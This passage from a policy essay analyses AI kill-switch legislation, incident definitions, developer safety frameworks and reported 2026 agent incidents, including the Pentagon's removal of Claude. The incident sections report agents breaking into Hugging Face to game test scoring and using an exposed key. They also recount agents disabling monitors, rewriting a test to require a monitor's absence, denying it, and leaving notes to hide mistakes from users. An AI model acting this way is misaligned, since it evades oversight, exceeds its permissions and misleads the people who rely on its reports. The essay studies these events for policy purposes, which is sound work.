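None of this applies during *red-teaming*, when testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or during other structured testing. The exclusion is reasonable because developers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a duty to report every provoked lie would discourage them. But its boundary is unclear. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, and Anadolu Agency notes that it might not have triggered the law. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ends once a model gets out of that environment. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

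### From the report to the shutdown order

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order the company to take action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The order could require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from answering requests or shut it down.

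The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied, which officials would then check. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

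Companies that break the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from AI takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine would exceed that revenue. A company that earns $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to defy an order for some time.

The bill's provision for a graduated response is weaker than its publicity suggests. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would "authorize and establish" a framework that runs from a slowdown to a full shutdown. Under the bill's text, the Secretary only has to *consider* requiring one. The framework would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, so it could start earlier than an emergency order. It could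 include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

So the bill creates no firm duty to move dependent services to a backup. The Secretary could consider the idea and reject it, perhaps because the bill also lists possible disruption to critical infrastructure among the things to consider. Even a strict rule would bind only the AI company, not the hospital or ministry that relies on it. An earlier version of the AI is also a limited backup, because it helps if an update has gone wrong but leaves the customer with the same supplier and possibly the same hidden flaw.

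### Five years without an incident

Suppose a state receives a million claims for disability benefits each year, and 2,000 caseworkers decide 500 claims each. The state hires an AI company covered by the bill to decide the simplest claims. The company's system does well, so each year the state gives it harder claims and does not replace the caseworkers who leave.

| Year | Claims the AI decides | Caseworkers left | Undecided claims per week after a shutdown |
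|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 25% | 1,500 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 45% | 1,100 | 8,700 |
| 4 | 65% | 700 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 80% | 400 | 15,400 |

If the system follows its instructions, hides nothing and makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, there is never a covered incident. The company keeps a working off switch and complies fully with the bill. By year 5, using the switch would do eight times as much damage as in year 1, but none of this is unintended conduct, because the state agreed to every extension.

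The system's mistakes might push the damage past the bill's $100 million threshold. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1 percent of the claims it decides, at a cost of $5,000 to each claimant. The damage would rise from $5 million in year 1 to $40 million in year 5, for a five-year total of about $112 million. The bill sets no period for counting damage, so an official could argue that the full total counts. The company could reply that the errors were separate events, or that caseworkers would have made just as many.

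The bill works much better if the system is misaligned and deliberately expanding its role. On a literal reading, a covered incident occurs as soon as the system starts pursuing its own goal or hides its intention from a monitor. Few alarm-based safeguards have such a low threshold. It would let the Secretary order a shutdown in year 1, when the state could still cope with one.

Several smaller mistakes could also expose the system. It might raise the limit on the size of claims it can approve without a human signature, which would be an unauthorised change to its operating rules. It might obtain its own weights or interfere with attempts to switch it off. The shutdown clause doesn't specify that the AI must be the one interfering, so employees who obstruct a lawful instruction might trigger it too.

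Recent events suggest that such slips happen. According to The Vanguard USA, in one of two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent removed a monitoring tool from a user's code and then denied it. The removal plausibly matches the bill's example of subverting a monitor. But the agent was apparently copying a reference file that had no monitor, and officials would have to decide whether that counts as pursuing an unintended goal. The denial is harder to classify because the agent lied to a person, and the concealment clause covers only monitoring and shutdown mechanisms.

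The weakness here is the bill's reliance on a visible sign, rather than its threshold. A company has to report only the incidents it knows about, and the bill doesn't require it to monitor for them, so a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. The Secretary could open an investigation and issue subpoenas, but would need some reason to suspect that particular system.

If companies do look carefully, they may file many minor reports, each of which would probably justify only a minor response. The bill doesn't require officials to add the reports up, as a cumulative detector would, or to record how much harder a shutdown has become since the previous report.

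### Objections to a federal kill switch

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient instead of competing to be safer, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He argues that American rules, which do not bind Chinese developers, could put American companies at a disadvantage, as he believes happened with commercial drones. He considers a government switch for any communications technology extremely dangerous if abused.

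The point about speed is convincing for a sudden attack, since a report could arrive two weeks after the event. It matters much less in the benefits case, where the government has years to act and the false baseline is a bigger problem. A company could show regulators a working off switch every year while its customers lost the ability to manage without the system, and everyone involved could believe they had dealt with the risk.

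The sponsors also give too little weight to the risk of abuse. Almost any serious malfunction might look like the pursuit of an unintended goal, and an order takes effect before a judge has seen it. The more the economy depends on a system, the more power the Act gives to whoever can switch it off. But the government is already improvising. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. A statute that provides for appeals and reports to Congress may be harder to abuse than an export law used this way.

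In the Senate, John Kennedy of Louisiana has proposed a separate AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill in September 2026, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said that AI would be "throughout the economy" and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. This is a fair complaint about a broad mandate, but it is also a reason to worry about the harm from removing AI, because a pharmacy that can't check prescriptions without the software will suffer in a shutdown whoever holds the switch.

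### Incidents in California, the European Union and federal guidance

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets stricter criteria for an incident than H.R. 9917 does. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

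The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across separate incidents. If AI systems in 100 hospitals each caused one death through unrelated errors, the total would be about twice the threshold, but no incident would come close to it.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The federal bill, H.R. 9917, has no such condition for concealment, so it would apply sooner to a misaligned AI's early mistakes.

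The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold for harm. It defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims for a breach of fundamental rights. The benefits system could meet it in year 1 if it operated in the EU and unlawfully discriminated against disabled claimants from one ethnic group.

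The voluntary federal guidance has no requirement of harm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, and says the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term for AI.

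Under the guidance, a *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The guidance also has a category for near-misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

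| Text | Harm needed for an incident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | None for concealment, interference with shutdown or loss of control; otherwise 10 deaths or $100 million | Bill in committee |
| SB 53 | Death or injury for loss of control; materially higher catastrophic risk for deception | State law |
| EU AI Act | One death, or serious harm of several other kinds | EU law |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | None, but the agent's action must be significant and uninstructed | Voluntary |

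Because of the word "uninstructed", the guidance does not treat it as a control incident when an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a document. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The same attack could be a covered incident under H.R. 9917 if it did $100 million in damage, since neither the developer nor the operator intended it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

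The word "uninstructed" matters even more for slow dependence. In the benefits case, the state gave the system every new task, so by definition the expansion cannot be a control incident or a near-miss, however far it goes.

### Duties that apply before anything happens

Some duties in these texts apply before any incident. The only important one in H.R. 9917 is to maintain the technical ability to shut a system down. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and report on new models when they release them. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which partly covers the in-house systems that H.R. 9917 seems not to cover. But these assessments use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply without considering gradual dependence.

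The federal guidance recommends giving agents only the access their tasks require. It also recommends a risk assessment before training, testing or deployment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that work should start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. These steps would make somebody ask why an agent needs each new permission. In the benefits case, there would always be a good answer, because the tasks keep growing.

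EU law comes closest to covering dependence, through its concept of *systemic risk*. This is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against theft, even if no incident has occurred. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing.

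The Commission can consider how many people use a model when deciding whether it belongs in this category. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This could draw attention to a widely used model before it has caused an incident. But the number of users is a poor measure of how hard a model would be to remove. Ten thousand firms that could each switch supplier within a week depend less on their model than the single state in the benefits case does.

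The AI Act also classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. However, an agency could meet both requirements even after its number of caseworkers had fallen from 2,000 to 400.

A rival US House bill, the Frontier Act, would add audits of AI developers. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could act before an incident, but a danger that takes five years to develop is unlikely to look imminent until late. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new requirements on risk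 transparency, audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective.

CISA has given more direct advice about dependence in guidance on the cost of using AI. In October 2026, CISA and cyber agencies from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended that organisations spread their work across several AI providers and that operators of critical infrastructure keep manual fallbacks ready, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports. The advice was meant for outages and exhausted quotas, but following it would have left the state with a usable off switch in year 5. The state could ignore this advice, whereas EU financial law requires banks to plan how they would leave technology suppliers that support their critical functions.

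## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and developers' danger thresholds

The AI Kill Switch Act and similar laws depend on somebody recognising an incident and acting. OpenAI's incidents of 2026 are a good test of whether people do, because the company has published much of what its staff saw, when they saw it and what they did. Several alarms went off before anyone stopped the agents.

### The breach of Hugging Face

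In May 2026 OpenAI was training a model for internal research. Some training tasks depended on files that the agents could not reach. On 12 May one agent left a note on a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found notes like this and replied. Within two weeks, agents that were supposed to work alone had a message board and unauthorised access to the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give the following dates:

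| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The work continued, and the leaders who handled the July incident did not know what the message board meant |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of the shared service, which had crashed | Rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July |
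| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity, then evidence of a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took passwords, source code and some private data. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and disclosed this the next day.

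METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents refused to take part because they thought it was wrong. One hesitated, then carried on when another agent posted "GO".

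The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

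In its explanation, OpenAI adds that the agents rarely gave up and readily adopted one another's goals. It also blames its own training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Getting around restrictions became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

Afterwards, OpenAI shut down the research model, paused some training of models meant for release, and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, can use tools during training or testing. When the monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity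 unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The signs were visible, and the response worked once somebody ordered it. The main failures were that the May observation did not reach the right people and the on-call staff decided in June to let the test continue. A more sensitive alarm might have helped, but OpenAI already had enough information on 27 June to stop the test.

### The wiki, Medicare and the total of 19

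In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the episode and not disclosed it. It said this was because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

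On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misbehaviour and published six more cases, which IT-Online describes in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). In one, a model answering a routine question about a Californian county used somebody else's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it needed and made them up. In another, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training that told their later selves to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

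The Australian case was more serious politically. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

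Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the total had reached 19 cases by 16 October. OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. The total grew as OpenAI searched its records and started to publish what it found, so the growth is not evidence that the agents were getting worse during the autumn. Anthropic also found incidents involving its own models by reviewing 141,006 past test runs. The Next Web goes too far in arguing that neither company had ever found a breakout through automated detection. An automated alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face breach, although the alert came six days after the attack had ended.

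### Agents that turned off their monitors

The October cases happened after OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring. On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from staff feedback on Slack, a workplace chat app, and told it not to post any messages while searching. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent first reasoned that this instruction did not cover safety alerts, but then decided that it did and had the alerts switched off. The monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

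In the second case, on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor while copying code and later denied it. It had instructions from another agent never to disable the monitor, but softened these to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" when it passed the job to a helper agent. Both agents then took the softer wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced an automated test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent, so the test would have failed if anyone later restored the monitor.

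OpenAI says both agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish a job. The models may instead have a specific tendency to avoid being monitored. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans to investigate by examining the models' internal activity and running paired tests, presumably ones that differ mainly in whether a monitor is in the way.

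Better instructions might fix an over-persistent agent, which would remove any obstacle, but an agent that specifically avoids monitoring may learn to do so more discreetly. Two cases are not enough to tell which kind these agents were, and neither hid its reasoning.

OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately, so the 30-minute rule presumably did not apply. No automatic system stopped the agents either. OpenAI has since updated the AI system that reviews its coding agents' actions so that it looks for and blocks attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require evidence that monitoring works for each type of job and to shut down jobs that don't meet this requirement. OpenAI had already seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled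 their own safety monitors*, 2026).

### O-ring damage before the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers investigated and found a reason to think the damage was tolerable, and the shuttle kept flying.

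| Flight | Damage | How NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches | Blamed holes in the protective putty and tested ways of applying it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and noted that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas got past the primary rings in two joints after a cold night | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
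| April 1985 | A primary ring failed to seal, and gas eroded the backup ring | Imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

Each decision made the next one easier. Any erosion was a surprise in 1981, but by 1984 engineers expected it and asked whether it stayed within a limit. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to the idea that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had a "safety factor of three". The design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, whatever margin was left.

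The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the January 1985 flight. They had little data to prove that cold was the cause. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the common story that they knowingly broke them to meet a schedule. After each sign of danger, they officially acknowledged the higher risk, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody is hiding anything.

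### How well normalization explains OpenAI's decisions

The events before the July breach fit this sequence closely. The crash was a sign of danger, and OpenAI formally opened a security incident. Staff reviewed the evidence, fixed the flaws they found and restarted the tests two days later. These local fixes were sensible, like the work on the putty. But agents had been defeating their restrictions for weeks, and OpenAI restarted the same tests without establishing why.

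Structural secrecy explains some of this better than acceptance does. The leaders who dealt with the July incident did not know how important the message board was, so they can't have decided it was acceptable. The team that saw it in May did not report it to people who could have judged it. NASA's engineers, by contrast, discussed O-ring damage openly at repeated flight reviews.

The wiki is a clearer case of normalization. OpenAI decided not to disclose it partly because it had already seen and reported that kind of behaviour. By this reasoning, the more familiar a type of misbehaviour is, the less it needs reporting. In a commentary on an earlier OpenAI disclosure, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained that "we have become numb to all this", and that developers expect misaligned models and respond only when there is a practical problem. But he also praised OpenAI in that case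 for pausing internal use of the model while it built new safeguards.

Anthropic may have gone through something similar. It told Congress that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outside targets, then withdrew the claim. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists this among criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have been handled better. A local explanation can be correct and still miss the problem. The test was misconfigured, but a well-aligned model would not take that as a reason to hack strangers.

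Normalization is a less convincing explanation of what happened after July. When people get used to similar events, their responses should weaken, roughly as NASA's did. OpenAI's responses became stronger. It did nothing in May, investigated in June, rebuilt a service in early July, and had halted the tests and the model by late July. It disclosed the October cases about two weeks after they happened, although they caused no outside damage. According to The Next Web, it also accepted a 20 percent increase in computing costs for new monitoring.

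Under the 30-minute rule, somebody has to show that continuing is safe. This reverses the burden of proof that did so much harm on the night before the Challenger launch, when the engineers had to show that flying was unsafe. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so dangerous behavior could still be normalized through decisions about which alerts count as severe. If agents disable their monitors every week and each case gets a routine rating, the rule will never apply.

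GPT-6 Astra is a better reason for concern. After the breach, OpenAI relied much more on reading its models' reasoning. It then released Astra, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI was not careless, since it announced the decline and added other protections. But if the next model is compared with Astra rather than with GPT-5.6 Sol, it could be as hard to monitor as Astra and still count as no worse than before, which is the moving-baseline problem described earlier for control charts.

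David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and argued that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his view that the companies are not nearly careful enough. Vaughan's account supports the emphasis on culture, since NASA had many rules and followed most of them. It is harder to say what would be evidence of an improved culture, other than a company stopping when doing so is expensive.

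### What a capability threshold triggers

The large developers also have safety frameworks meant to work before an incident. A framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes tests for it. It also sets out the safeguards the company must have in place once a model has that ability. In the strictest version, the company promises not to release the model, or not to keep training it, until the safeguards are ready.

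OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability in a risk area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Critical cybersecurity capability means, roughly, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the model in almost exactly these terms. It lists protections the company added, including stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and an alignment test that the model had to pass before internal use.

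After the model crossed the threshold, OpenAI added safeguards and released it. The framework worked as designed, but people who hear "critical threshold" may expect a model that crosses it to stay switched off. Much depends on whether the safeguards are adequate, which OpenAI judges itself. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). An internal group of safety leaders still assesses models under the framework.

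Anthropic used to have the firmer promise, committing in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Anthropic also plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, keep a public roadmap of safety work, and have senior executives, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust sign off on big advances in capability.

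Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's strategy has always been to push its rivals toward careful development by showing that it is possible, and Amodei argues that this works far better from the front of the field. If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, it would lose that influence and the world might be no safer. This is a serious argument, and an unconditional promise to pause could do harm. But Anthropic will be able to make the same argument at every future threshold, and the argument will get stronger as the race gets closer.

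Mowshowitz objects that people made important decisions relying on the old promise, and that the new policy depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. Another objection is that if a company cannot tell whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that seems to be a reason to slow down rather than to drop the rule.

AI capabilities have become hard to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the company's second risk report, notes that models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research that the tests can't show how much further their abilities go. Later in the year, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,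 METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

The thresholds are also a poor guide to entrenchment because they measure what a model can do rather than how much people depend on it. A model could become almost impossible to remove from hospitals and ministries without gaining any new ability.

### METR's review of Anthropic's "low" risk

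Anthropic's published estimate of the risk from misalignment has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use that summer. The August 2026 risk report raised the rating for high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed several lapses, including one in which a group of agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

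METR assessed the rating in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. It concluded this mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because it trusted the safeguards or the alignment training.

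METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about detection makes the rating weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's methods produce a rating of "low" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 60 percent of the time when it is higher. A reader who was 70 percent confident that the risk is low should be only about 78 percent confident after reading the report. If the methods produced "low" just 10 percent of the time when the risk was higher, the same reader should end up about 95 percent confident.

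METR agrees mainly because the models' abilities are limited, and that reason also won't hold for long, because AI companies are working as hard as they can to remove those limits. Once the limits are gone, the case for low risk will have to rest on the safeguards and alignment training that METR found unconvincing. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it has time to improve both, though the speed of its own research suggests it may not have much.

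METR's work is less informative about slow entrenchment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, assessed the danger of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a machine-made summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, indirect undermining of human control was outside the report's scope. This is a sensible limit for a first attempt, but it means a good result would reveal little about whether the companies could manage without their agents.

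### What the companies were willing to stop

The strongest evidence against normalization is that both companies have held back models or training. OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* adds that the model reportedly showed more deception than earlier models. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. For comparison, NASA kept launching shuttles with the same joint for more than four years after it first found the damage.

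In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

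So a developer can still pause after dropping its promise to pause. But Anthropic chose when the delay would start, how long it would last and what work could continue, and it kept doing smaller-scale research. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay may matter more for the security work it allows and the precedent it sets than for the time it gains.

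The pauses are also weaker evidence about entrenchment because none of them involved a model in wide use. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers, and Anthropic's next model did not exist yet. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI shut it down within days of discovering what it had done. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, but it was already a commercial product, and OpenAI kept selling it.

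OpenAI had a safety reason for treating GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model differently. The agents in the attack ran without the safeguards in customers' versions, and in later tests those safeguards cut the tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. But removing GPT-5.6 Sol would also have disrupted many businesses, while removing the research model disrupted almost nobody. OpenAI's decisions therefore show that it will stop a model few people need, but not whether it would stop one that many people rely on.

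## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026, during a war, the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's Claude, which many of its staff relied on. The dispute was about the limits Anthropic set on military use, not misaligned behaviour, so nobody first had to discover a hidden danger or agree on what ambiguous evidence meant. The case therefore tests only whether a large organisation can remove an embedded AI system on order.

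The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. The two bans were only contract terms, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using the model.

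### From adoption to a deadline

In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it was the first company to deploy frontier AI models on classified government networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. Seven months later, Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, where it ran through a partnership with the data company Palantir, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified systems, so the Pentagon had no replacement ready for Claude in its most sensitive work.

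On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on Claude. If it refused, he would bar it as a *supply-chain risk*, a label for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was too risky to keep using, while the second implied that the military needed it. The district court rightly found these positions inconsistent, but a customer that depends heavily on a supplier it has fallen out with might well consider both.

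| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gives the Pentagon six months |
| 3–5 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 5 or 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Claude's removal from all systems within 180 days |
| May | Seven other companies agree to supply AI for classified networks |
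| Early September | The 180 days run out |
| 10 September | The Pentagon says about 90 percent of the work has moved |
| October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

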